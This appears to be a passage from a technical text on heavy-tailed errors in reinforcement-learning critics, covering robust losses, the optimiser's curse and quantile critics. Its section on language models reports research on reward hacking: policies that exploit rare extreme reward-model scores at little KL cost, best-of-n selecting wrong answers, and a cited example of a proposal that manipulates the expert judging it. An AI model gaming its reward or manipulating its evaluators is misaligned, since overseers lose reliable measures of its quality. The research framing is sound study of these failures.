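The Huber loss is δ²/2 for errors up to a cutoff k and k|δ| − k²/2 beyond it. Its pull equals δ up to the cutoff and stays at k from there on. For the risky action, the prediction q settles where the pulls balance:

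0.99(10 − q) = 0.01k

The solution is q = 10 − k/99, which is 9.99 for k = 1. The prediction reaches the true mean of 5 only at k = 495, where the cutoff no longer limits the errors from crashes.

The Student-t loss, (ν + 1)/2 · log(1 + δ²/(νs²)), reduces the influence of very large errors in the same way as the fit by Bossaerts and colleagues, and it works with gradient descent.

Garg and colleagues, who argued that TD errors follow a Gumbel distribution, derive a loss from that assumption. With z = δ/τ, where τ is the assumed scale, it is

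e^z − z − 1

In Gumbel regression, each target y moves the prediction in proportion to (e^z − 1)/τ, where z = (y − prediction)/τ. This grows exponentially for targets above the prediction and never exceeds 1/τ in size for targets below it. The regression loss is lowest when the prediction equals τ log E[exp(y/τ)], rather than the mean of y. If y is a loss instead of a return, this value is exactly the entropic risk with b = 1/τ. With τ = 10, Gumbel regression on the returns of the risky action gives 9.9, but on the same numbers counted as losses it gives a loss of 444. The same function can therefore produce an optimistic critic or a very cautious one, depending on whether y is a return or a loss.

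Garg and colleagues use the Gumbel loss to estimate the value of the best actions, not to measure risk. When the environment is random, they train the action values with squared error, because the Gumbel loss would overestimate those values by giving too much weight to lucky outcomes.

The table compares the losses on two problems. The last column shows how much data each loss needs, relative to squared error, to reach the same precision in large samples when the noise follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1.

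| Loss | Pull of a large error | Value learned for the risky action (true mean 5) | Data needed with Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | keeps growing | 5 | 100% |
| Huber, k = 1 | constant | 9.99 | 51% |
| Absolute | constant | 10 | 62% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 and s = 1 | shrinks | 10 | 50% |
| Gumbel, τ = 10 | exponential on one side | 9.9 | no finite estimate |

Huber and Student-t losses halve the data needed when the noise is symmetric, but when it is asymmetric, they almost eliminate the crash's effect on the learned value. A designer who has seen only a histogram of errors with no crash in it can't tell whether the noise is symmetric.

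### Why the Gumbel loss is unstable

An error of +10τ has about 22,000 times as much influence on the prediction as an error of −10τ. With power-law noise, the average of the exponential is infinite, so the loss has no minimum. Garg and colleagues report that training sometimes diverged on maze tasks when τ was below 1.

Their published code has two safeguards: it limits z to a fixed range, and it divides the loss for the whole batch by the exponential of the largest z. An error outside the range has a gradient of zero, so the prediction doesn't respond to it. If the error is above an upper limit of 5, it also makes every other gradient in the batch about 150 times smaller, so the critic learns very little from that batch.

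Omura and colleagues tested the loss on simulated Gumbel data with true and assumed scales of 0.5, 2 and 10. When the scales matched, a few updates were enough. When the assumed scale was much too small, the gradients diverged and learning collapsed. They replace the exponential with the first terms of its series:

z²/2! + z³/3! + … + zⁿ/n!, with n even

This is a squared loss at n = 2 and approaches the Gumbel loss as n grows. The version with n = 8 did better than the original on most of the five simulated-control tasks, particularly at small τ. Versions with n = 4 and n = 12 also trained stably.

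The series is more stable than an exponential but not robust to outliers. At n = 8, an error of +10τ has a pull of about 4,850/τ, compared with 10/τ for the n = 2 loss. An error of −10τ has a pull of about 1,140/τ, compared with 1/τ under the Gumbel loss. With power-law noise, the average loss is finite only if the tail index exceeds n.

### The generalised Gaussian loss

Kim and colleagues let the critic learn the shape of the errors as well as the value. They use the generalised Gaussian density

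f(δ) = β/(2sΓ(1/β)) · exp(−(|δ|/s)^β)

where s is the scale and β the shape. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

(|δ|/s)^β − log(β/s) + log Γ(1/β)

apart from a constant. Under this loss, the pull of a large error grows like |δ|^(β−1). It is proportional to the error at β = 2, constant at β = 1, and smaller for larger errors when β is below 1. As β falls, the excess kurtosis rises from 0 at β = 2 to 0.76 at β = 1.5, 3 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.5. These are all exponential-type tails, lighter than any power law.

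In Kim and colleagues' method, each critic has a second output that predicts β for every state-action pair, while s stays at 1. They say they fix s because the simpler model trains more stably and β already affects the variance. But β then has to describe both the size of the errors and the shape of their tail. With s = 1, the variance is Γ(3/β)/Γ(1/β), which is 0.5 at β = 2, 2 at β = 1 and 120 at β = 0.5. Suppose the errors in some state are exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The only member of the family with the right variance has a β of about 0.6 and an excess kurtosis of about 12. A low β can therefore mean large errors, heavy tails or both.

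The released code uses β|δ| in place of |δ|^β, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is either β or −β, whatever the size of the error. A critic trained on this loss therefore learns the median target for each state and action, which is 10 for the risky action.

The best β for this loss falls as the average absolute error grows, from 1 at an error of 0.42 to 0.5 at 3.7 and 0.25 at 24. Once a critic predicts 10 for the risky action, the crashes give that action an average error of 5, so its β is about 0.45. A safe action whose value the critic has learned exactly has a β of about 2.2. An error on the risky action therefore affects the critic only about a fifth as much as an error on the safe one.

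Kim and colleagues add another weight, proportional to β, which they call risk-averse weighting. The formula in version 3 of the paper normalises this weight across the transitions in a batch, but the released code normalises it across the five critics for each transition, so the critics that predict the smallest errors count most. The name is misleading in the context of safety, because the weighting reduces the influence of noisy training data but does not steer the agent away from dangerous actions. Where the noise comes from a real hazard, the weighting can make those actions more likely.

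### Weighting by disagreement between critics

The second part of their loss uses the disagreement between the five critics. An earlier method, batch inverse variance weighting, gives a transition less weight when the critics' value predictions vary widely. Kim and colleagues use the variance of the critics' TD errors instead and call the result batch inverse error variance weighting. The weight of a transition is

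1/(c·v + ξ)

where v is the variance of the five errors, c is a correction that depends on kurtosis, and ξ is a constant that keeps a few transitions from dominating the batch. The code multiplies these normalised weights by the absolute errors and adds the result to the main loss with a factor of 0.1.

The correction comes from a standard problem in statistics. A sample variance from n values with excess kurtosis κ has a variance of σ⁴(κ/n + 2/(n − 1)). Multiplying it by a constant c below 1 introduces some bias but reduces the scatter, and the mean squared error is smallest at

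c = 1/(κ/n + (n + 1)/(n − 1))

This formula assumes κ is known, but the method uses a noisy estimate from five errors. That estimate always lies between about −3.3 and 5, so the correction, which is 1/(κ/5 + 1.5) for n = 5, ranges only from 0.4 to 1.2. Kurtosis can therefore change a weight by at most a factor of three, while the variance of the errors can easily differ between transitions by factors of hundreds.

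The correction also gives more weight to transitions with higher estimated kurtosis, which may surprise a reader who expects high kurtosis to mean less trust. With five critics, the kurtosis estimate reaches 5 when four agree and one differs, and −3.3 when they split into two tight groups of three and two. If the variance is 5 in both cases, the corrected variance is 2 with one outlying critic and 6 with the split. When ξ is small, the transition with one outlying critic therefore gets three times as much weight as the one with the split.

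This term reduces the weight of situations that are rare in the critics' training data, because their estimates tend to differ there. Rare hazards are often among those situations. However, the term doesn't measure the spread of outcomes. All five critics receive the same reward, so a crash that ends the episode shifts their errors by the same amount and leaves the variance across critics unchanged.

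### What the experiments support

Kim and colleagues tested the method mainly with SAC and PPO. Version 3 reports that SAC learned faster and reached higher returns with a learned β than with a learned variance, especially on the HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks, where the learned variance slowed training. The other results are less consistent:

- Weighting by β improved early learning but did not reliably improve final performance.
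- Including kurtosis and error variance in the ensemble term gave results close to the older weighting method, with some better final scores.
- Learning the scale as well as the shape made results worse, most clearly on the Ant task.
- With DQN, weighting by β brought no similar gain, and the unweighted loss learned slightly faster.
- In the original environments, without the noise that the researchers had added, the differences were smaller and mixed.

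The version 3 plots of SAC use ten random seeds. The July 2026 version gives no seed counts, so a reader can't judge whether its smaller differences exceed the usual variation between training runs. The comparisons measure typical returns, not the worst episodes.

The July version withdraws or narrows several claims from version 3. In version 3, the difference between the exact loss and the released one was described as negligible in practice. The July version describes the released loss as "a different surrogate objective", so theorems about the exact likelihood do not automatically apply to it. Version 3 presented the match between the learned β and the error histograms as strong evidence that one parameter was enough, while the July version describes the curves as capturing part of the pooled shape on one task. Version 3 also based the β weighting on a theorem about stochastic dominance,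 a way of ranking distributions by risk. According to the revised appendix, that theorem does not directly cover a family whose scale is fixed at 1.

Even with these corrections, the method may improve training. A loss that limits each error's influence is a reasonable choice for noisy targets, and the gains may come from that. But the experiments do not show that β measures tail weight, so a designer should not use it as a risk estimate.

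### How down-weighting hides a hazard

A large error may come from a faulty sensor or a wrongly recorded reward, in which case it is correct to give it less weight. It may also reflect a real loss, which should count in estimates of both the mean and the tail. A designer cannot tell which from the size of the error, and has to look at what happened in the transition, for example by replaying it in a simulator.

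Bootstrapping can turn a small bias at each step into a large bias in the value. Suppose every step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a reward of −500 and otherwise has a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.05 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the true value is −5. A critic that learns the median target predicts 0. Its errors are zero on 99.99% of steps, so most summaries of its training errors would look excellent.

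The agent's behaviour can then make the bias worse. If the critic overrates the dangerous action, the agent takes it more often and crashes more, but a loss with a bounded gradient still gives the crashes too little weight to correct the value. A squared-error critic would eventually lower its estimate in response to the same crashes.

Squared error with a shrinking step size converges to the right mean whenever the variance is finite, though sometimes slowly. Skipping updates above a rising threshold makes this work even when the variance is infinite. Huber and Student-t losses estimate the mean better from limited data if the noise is roughly symmetric. All of these methods produce a single central value, so none of them estimates a tail. Gumbel regression on losses gives a tail-sensitive number, the entropic risk, but only if the tails are light enough for the exponential average to exist.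 A fitted generalised Gaussian could in principle provide tail probabilities, but it would need a learned scale, the exact likelihood and enough data from each state. Even then, it would underestimate the probability of very large errors if the tail follows a power law.

### Separate critics for the mean and the tail

One way out of the conflict is to train two critics on the same experience. One learns the average of ordinary returns with a robust loss. The other learns the average of the worst fraction p with no down-weighting. For any distribution,

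mean return = (1 − p) × average of the ordinary returns + p × average of the worst returns

For the risky action at p = 1%, this gives 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−490) = 5. The robust critic's estimate of 10 is now correct, because it covers only the ordinary returns. The tail critic estimates the CVaR directly, and the agent can weight the two estimates according to its risk measure.

The separation also limits the effect of tail noise. At p = 1%, an error of 100 in the tail average changes the combined mean by only 1. But the separation adds no information about the tail, so when the tail index is 2 or below, the tail critic still needs a fitted tail model or a great deal of data.

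A second network roughly doubles the computation needed to train the critic, but this is a modest increase, as the method of Kim and colleagues already trains five. Getting enough data is harder, because so few returns fall in the tail. The designer can keep crashes in a separate memory and replay them more often, but must then weight the loss to correct for the change in frequency. If crashes make up 10% of the tail critic's training data and 1% of real outcomes, each crash needs a weight of 0.1 and every other outcome a weight of 1.1.

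The split is also difficult because a single TD error is not enough to tell whether the whole return will fall in the worst 1%, so the tail critic needs complete returns or a learned return distribution. A single critic that learns the whole distribution can provide both the mean and the CVaR without a second network, but how it stores the distribution matters. Bossaerts and colleagues ran a critic that stores it as a histogram between −30 and 30. Extreme rewards pushed the critic's estimates outside that range, and at one point in a run it placed all the probability for two of the four state-action pairs in the lowest bin.

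For rewards like the S&P 500 returns, with finite variance and plenty of data, an ordinary mean critic is enough and only the tail needs extra work. A robust critic for the ordinary returns is worth using when the tail index is near or below 2, or when faulty measurements are common. If the designer keeps an existing robust critic as an estimate of the full mean, the designer can check it against the tail critic. No return of the risky action exceeds 10, so if the worst 1% of returns average −490, the full mean cannot exceed 5. If the mean critic predicts 10, its estimate omits the crashes, and the agent should not act on its ranking until the designer has corrected it.

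## How choosing the highest-valued action selects errors

Choosing the action with the highest predicted value favours actions whose errors happen to be positive, so the prediction for the chosen action tends to be too high, even if the critic is right on average about every action. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Heavy-tailed errors can make the overestimate much larger, and they can also mean that a high prediction no longer indicates a good action.

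### Why unbiased estimates become optimistic

Suppose an agent has ten copies of the risky action with the 1% crash, each with a true mean return of 5, and has tried each one 100 times. Every average is an unbiased estimate. But each action has a 37% chance of showing no crash, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has an average of exactly 10. The agent chooses that one and expects 10, although the true mean is 5. The chosen action's recorded returns are also identical, so it looks free of risk.

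The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action. That estimate is right on average, so the expected highest estimate is at least the best action's true value. The chosen action can't be worth more than the best action. The gap between the expected highest estimate and the chosen action's true value tends to be widest when many actions have similar true values.

In Q-learning, this bias enters the training targets. In the error model of Garg and colleagues, it remains even after averaging over many critics, and Omura and colleagues call it an overestimation bias. It also accumulates through bootstrapping. If fresh errors raise the maximum by b in every state, the overestimate B settles where B = γ(B + b), so

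B = γb/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.1 per update makes the predictions 9.9 too high. Actor-critic methods have the same problem, because the actor learns to find actions whose values the critic overestimates.

### How the tail sets the size of the bias

If all actions have the same true value, the bias is the expected largest error. The table gives this bias for independent errors with mean 0 and variance 1.

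| Number of actions | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 81 |

The shape of the tail hardly matters with ten actions, but it matters more as the number of actions, n, grows. The expected maximum error grows roughly like √(2 ln n) for Gaussian errors, like ln n for Laplace errors and like n^(1/a) for a power law with tail index a. For tails between Laplace and power law that fall like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected maximum grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ).

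When one network predicts the values of all actions, its estimates share much of their error. The shared part does not affect which action is chosen, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount. Choosing among a thousand similar actions may therefore produce no more bias than choosing among a few actions with independent errors.

### What a very high estimate implies about true value

Write the estimate as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a randomly chosen action, measured from the average action, and X is an independent error with mean zero. If both are Gaussian, then

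E[V | U = u] = u·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

If true values and estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, an action's expected true value is half its estimate. The action with the highest estimate out of 1,000 has an expected estimate of 4.6 and an expected true value of 2.3. On average, the agent gets less than it estimated but more than it would by choosing at random.

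This changes when the error has a heavier tail than the value. In the table below, V is Gaussian and both V and X have variance 1.

| Estimate | Expected true value, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With Student-t errors, an action with an estimate of 3 is a much better choice than one with an estimate of 20. If the true value V equals v, an estimate of u requires an error of u − v. For a power-law error with index a, the density at u − v is about 1 + (a + 1)v/u times the density at u when u is large. This factor is nearly 1 for every plausible v, so the estimate provides almost no information about V. Averaging over V gives an expected true value of about (a + 1)·Var(V)/u, or 4/u here. For a Gaussian error with variance 1, the corresponding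 factor contains exp(uv), which gives more weight to high values of v as u grows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that E[V | U ≥ t] approaches the overall mean E[V] as t grows. The result requires that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, and X is subexponential, which means that a large sum of two independent errors almost always comes from one large error. The tail of V must also be lighter than that of X by a factor of more than t.

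The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t:

- Below −h, V is very low and X must exceed t + h, which is too rare to matter.
- Between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat that conditioning on a high estimate barely changes the distribution of V.
- Between h and t − h, both V and X must be fairly large, which is much rarer than one very large error.
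- Above t − h, V is large by itself, which is much rarer than X being large because V has the lighter tail.

Almost all the probability ends up in the range from −h to h, where V keeps its original distribution.

A companion theorem shows that if the tails of the errors fall faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expectation of V grows without bound as t increases. The tails of Laplace errors fall only exponentially, which is why their column in the table levels off. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, as may happen with investments that occasionally pay off enormously, the highest estimates come almost entirely from V.

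Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is Gaussian with variance 1, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. Removing the errors on the best and worst actions seems like an improvement, yet it stops the true value from rising with the estimate. (They put its limit at 0. It is actually 1, because a high estimate still favours the top of the range from −1 to 1.)

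### Language models trained on learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The score is an imperfect estimate of an answer's quality, so developers usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the score. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one, averaged over the new model's answers.

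Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the original model's scores exceed x with probability x^(−3) for x above 1, so the mean is 1.5. A new model behaves almost identically but raises the probability of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Its mean score is about 16.5, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02.

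More generally, giving scores above t a total probability of c/t raises the mean by at least about c, at a KL cost of roughly

(c/t)·ln(c/(t·P(score > t)))

This KL divergence goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. It does not if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm then grows in proportion to t, and it increases without limit if the tail is Gaussian. If the true quality of answers is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero means that average quality barely changes. The score can then grow indefinitely while the answers are no better than the original model's.

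The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider the failure more likely if developers cap the divergence at a fixed level. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing, and a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier online post about this work, objected that such an outcome is no worse than the starting point. The objection is fair if errors are independent of quality, but errors that depend on quality can make the outcome worse than the start. Another commenter gave the example of a proposal that manipulates the expert who judges it.

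Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random token sequences had a heavy tail, though the Hill estimate corresponded to a tail index of about 5 over part of the range. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could use to raise its mean score much without a large KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the mean score by about 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.

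These results suggest light tails, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about rarer answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed scores are also not enough for safety. Earlier experiments found that optimising a learned reward too hard reduces true quality, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and find a heavy tail where there is none. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) fitted tails to toxicity scores for four language models. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the fits implied a tail index of about 1. After a log-odds transformation that removed the bounds, the tails were no heavier than exponential. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the tail considerably, but with 30,000 prompts the difference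 almost disappeared.

### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat it as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Their analysis shows how selection can fail with purely Gaussian scores. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, the two maxima are roughly equal at

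n* = exp((difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 90. Beyond that, more samples make a wrong answer increasingly likely to be selected. This is consistent with the theorem about light-tailed errors because here the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using several reward models. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also tested a rule that estimates n* from the unlabelled scores and stops sampling there. With the reward model that failed most often, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the datasets where extra samples did harm. It did not improve accuracy on the others. The rule assumes that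 the group of answers with the higher average score is correct, so it can fail when a reward model gives wrong answers the higher average score.

### Limiting how hard the policy optimises

A penalty based on chi-squared divergence handles rare extreme scores better than KL. It averages the square of the probability ratio under the original policy and subtracts 1. The increase in the mean score is the covariance between the score and this ratio, so

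increase in mean score ≤ √(chi-squared divergence × variance of the original scores)

The policy that exploited scores above 10,000 had a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Capping the chi-squared divergence at 1 would limit the increase in expected score to one standard deviation. The same inequality applies to true quality, so the cap would also limit real improvement to one standard deviation. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that this probably makes the approach useful only when the original policy is already capable.

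*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. It proves that this can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. In its experiments, penalising these changes worked better than penalising changes in action probabilities alone.

Zhang and colleagues study a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which include a logarithmic version of chi-squared. They prove that penalties based on these divergences keep reward inflation finite for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ). Their proof does not cover power laws, but the inequality above covers those with finite variance. In their experiments, they raised reward-model scores to powers of up to 10 to make the tails heavier. The score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties.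 They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty.

Best-of-n is limited in that it can make no answer more than n times as likely as before. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores is even gentler. In a simulated example with up to 80 samples, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this reduced the optimiser's curse while keeping a competitive reward. But when the scores are reliable, caution passes over good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the level of caution for each prompt. It is more cautious when the tail is "heavy", which for its bounded scores means that many answers score near the maximum, not that extreme scores are possible.

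### Double estimators and the lowest of several critics

A double estimator uses one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second critic's prediction for the chosen action is unbiased. In Q-learning, the target becomes

r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

This corrects the prediction but not the choice, which still favours actions that the first critic overestimates. Because a* may not be the best action, the target also tends to underestimate the best available value. Splitting the data between the critics makes both less accurate. If each critic is trained on 50 of the 100 tries of the risky action, the second critic's prediction averages 5, but it is 10 in 61% of cases. If both critics are trained on the same crash-free data, both predict 10, so the method has no effect.

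Taking the lower of two critics' predictions, as SAC and TD3 do, also affects which action is chosen, because an action's value is now overestimated only if both critics overestimate it. If their errors are independent, this squares the probability of a large overestimate, which doubles the tail index, from 3 to 6 for the Student-t errors in the first table. For 1,000 equally good actions, the expected overestimate falls from 3.2 to 2.0 with Gaussian errors and from 8.0 to 1.9 with Student-t errors, so the heavier tail no longer makes the bias worse.

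Taking the lower of two critics' predictions introduces pessimism. With a single action and independent Gaussian errors, the lower prediction is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. Large negative errors also become about twice as common, because either critic can cause one. An agent may then avoid a good action whose value one critic badly underestimates, and if it never tries the action, it never collects the data to correct the error.

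These benefits shrink when the critics share data and make the same errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of errors. It also notes that organisations usually train only one reward model per domain because of the cost.

### When a Gaussian confidence bound is too narrow

A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple k of the estimated standard error from each prediction, and the agent chooses the action with the highest bound. This penalises actions with little data, but it also discourages exploration. The k needed depends on the shape of the errors and the number of actions. For all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with about 95% probability, each can have only a 0.005% chance of failing. This requires k = 3.9 for Gaussian errors, 6.5 for Laplace errors and 16 for Student-t errors with 3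 degrees of freedom.

If a designer uses 3.9 when the errors follow that Student-t distribution, about three of the 1,000 bounds fail on average, and there is a 96% chance that at least one fails. The agent is likely to choose an action whose bound has failed, because it picks the action with the highest bound. For a single action and a failure probability of 5%, the Gaussian bound is slightly too wide, just as a Gaussian critic overstates the 5% VaR. The bound becomes too narrow when the agent compares many actions or needs a very small probability of failure.

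If the variance is finite, averaging more returns makes the error in the mean closer to Gaussian, though the far tail converges last. The estimated standard error may also be wrong. With five critics whose errors are independent and Gaussian, a bound that should fail 2.5% of the time must be 2.8 estimated standard errors from their average, instead of the 2.0 that would be enough if the standard error were known. The estimate also misses any error shared by all the critics, because it is calculated from their disagreement.

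The extreme case is the action that had no crashes in its 100 tries. Its returns are all 10, so its estimated standard error is zero and its lower bound is 10 for any k. A more realistic bound takes the number of tries into account. After 100 tries without a crash, a 95% upper limit on the crash probability is about 3%. If the designer knows that a crash returns −490, the lower bound on the mean is then about −5. Without some limit on the size of the loss, there is no finite lower bound on the mean.

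Errors on rare bad outcomes matter even more if the agent chooses by CVaR, because CVaR can give the worst trajectories up to 1/p times their ordinary weight (Ni and Lai, 2026, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*). A lower bound on the mean return does not protect against these magnified errors, so the agent needs a confidence bound on the CVaR itself.

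## Quantile critics and training against the tail

A quantile critic learns the tail of the return distribution from experience, whereas a Gaussian critic calculates it from a mean and a standard deviation. The quantile critic predicts many quantiles of the return, and the average of the worst ones gives the CVaR. This removes the Gaussian assumption, but the critic needs enough quantiles and enough data in the tail. With 32 quantiles, even a perfectly trained critic can miss a crash that has a 1% probability.

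### Learning a distribution by bootstrapping

An ordinary critic moves its prediction towards r + γQ(s′, a′). The distributional Bellman update does the same with the whole distribution of the return, written Z:

Z(s, a) ← the distribution of r + γZ(s′, a′)

The distributional update multiplies each possible return from the next state by γ, adds the reward, and weights the results by the probabilities of the next states and actions. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent collects a reward of 1, then takes the risky action with the 1% crash. The risky action returns 10 or −490, so the return one step earlier is 10 with probability 99% and −440 with probability 1%. Its mean is 5.5, the same value the ordinary update gives (1 + 0.9 × 5).

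For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge because each update multiplies the largest gap between two distributions, taken over all states and actions, by at most γ. The gap is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which compares the distributions' quantiles level by level. This argument no longer applies when the agent also changes its policy to choose the actions with the highest mean, but a longer proof still shows convergence to the best policy.

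### The pinball loss

The quantile at level τ is the value that an outcome stays below with probability τ. When outcomes are losses, the VaR at tail mass p is the quantile at level 1 − p. When they are returns, the worst outcomes are at quantile levels near zero.

To learn a quantile, the critic minimises the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a prediction θ it equals

τ(y − θ) if y is above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y is below θ

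The earlier action A loses nothing in 90% of cases, 10 in 9% and 100 in 1%. With τ at 95%, a prediction of 10 is too high by 10 in 90% of cases, which contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to the average quantile loss. It is too low by 90 in 1% of cases, which contributes 0.01 × 0.95 × 90 = 0.855, for a total of 1.305. A prediction of 0 gives 1.805 and a prediction of 100 gives 4.905, so 10 is the best of the three. It is also the VaR of action A at p = 5%.

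In training, an outcome above the prediction raises the prediction by the step size times τ, and an outcome below lowers it by the step size times 1 − τ. At τ = 99% the upward steps are 99 times as large as the downward ones, so the prediction settles where 1% of outcomes lie above it. The steps don't depend on how far an outcome is from the prediction. A loss of 101 and a loss of a million both raise a prediction of 100 by the same amount, so the method works even when the mean is infinite. A robust mean critic gets the same protection against extreme outcomes by giving up information about the tail, which a quantile critic can record in its other outputs.

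### Fixed and implicit quantile networks

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first of the two standard designs. The network has N outputs per action, each representing 1/N of the probability. Output i learns the quantile at the midpoint of its slice, level (2i − 1)/(2N), because that value has the smallest average distance to the quantiles in the slice. For each transition, the algorithm computes N targets by multiplying each predicted quantile of the next action by γ and adding r. It then applies the pinball loss to every pairing of a target with an output. This design needs no range set in advance, unlike the histogram critic in the tests by Bossaerts and colleagues, which extreme rewards pushed out of its range.

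Dabney and colleagues prove that the update is still a contraction when the critic keeps only N quantiles. The critic therefore converges to a unique answer, but the proof does not show that this answer is the true distribution. They also compared a 32-quantile critic with 1,000 simulated returns in a windy grid world, and the average gap between the critic's quantiles and the simulated ones shrank with training. That average gives the worst 1% of returns only 1% of the weight, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in the tail. On 57 Atari games, a version with 200 quantiles reached a median score of 211% of the human level, compared with 178% for the histogram critic. Both agents chose actions by estimated mean return.

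The second design takes the level τ as an input and returns the quantile at that level, so one network covers every level from 0 to 1. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on randomly drawn levels and found that eight per update gave most of the benefit. To estimate CVaR for the worst 10% of returns, the agent draws levels uniformly between 0 and 0.1 and averages the predicted quantiles for each action. It then picks the action with the highest average. Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws for each decision.

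Dabney and colleagues tried this rule on six Atari games. The agent that used CVaR at 10% scored much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault but did somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the lowest-scoring episodes improved. The researchers could not explain the gains, but suggested that risk aversion may amount to staying alive longer, which many games reward. They also left open whether learning converges when the agent acts on a risk measure. Lim and Malik showed that this rule can miss both the static and the nested optimum.

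### What 32 quantiles leave out

When outcomes are counted as losses, the highest of 32 midpoint quantile levels is 63/64, or 98.4%. The critic doesn't represent the distribution beyond that level, so it gives the same CVaR at p = 1% and p = 0.1%. The table shows the CVaR that critics with no training error would compute for a Student-t loss with 3 degrees of freedom, mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 10%, the 32-quantile critic averages its three highest outputs and the fourth at one-fifth weight.

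| Estimate | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 1.68 | 4.04 | 8.90 |
| 32 exact quantiles | 1.53 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 200 exact quantiles | 1.64 | 3.61 | 4.30 |
| Gaussian formula, exact standard deviation | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.37 |

At p = 1% the 32-quantile critic is further from the truth than the Gaussian one it is supposed to improve on.

The critic does even worse on the risky action, where its mean and CVaR both leave out the crash. The lowest of the 32 quantile levels is 1.6%, above the 1% crash probability, so all 32 outputs learn a return of 10. With 64 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.8% and its output learns the crash return of −490. But that output represents 1.6% of the probability, so the estimated mean is 2.2 instead of 5.

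Bootstrapping makes the problem more serious because the critic discards whatever falls between its quantile levels at every update. Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that gives a reward of −500 and ends the episode. The chance of a crash over a whole episode is 9.5%, which 32 quantiles could easily represent. But in each one-step target, the crash has a probability of only 0.01% plus whatever crash probability the next state's quantiles already include. At the last step they include none, so the lowest quantile misses the 0.01%, and the target for the state before it is built from a distribution without crashes. A critic trained this way with the plain pinball loss predicts no crash losses in any state. It would need more than 5,000 evenly spaced quantiles to represent the crash in a single step. Training on complete returns avoids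 this, but the targets are noisier and learning is slower.

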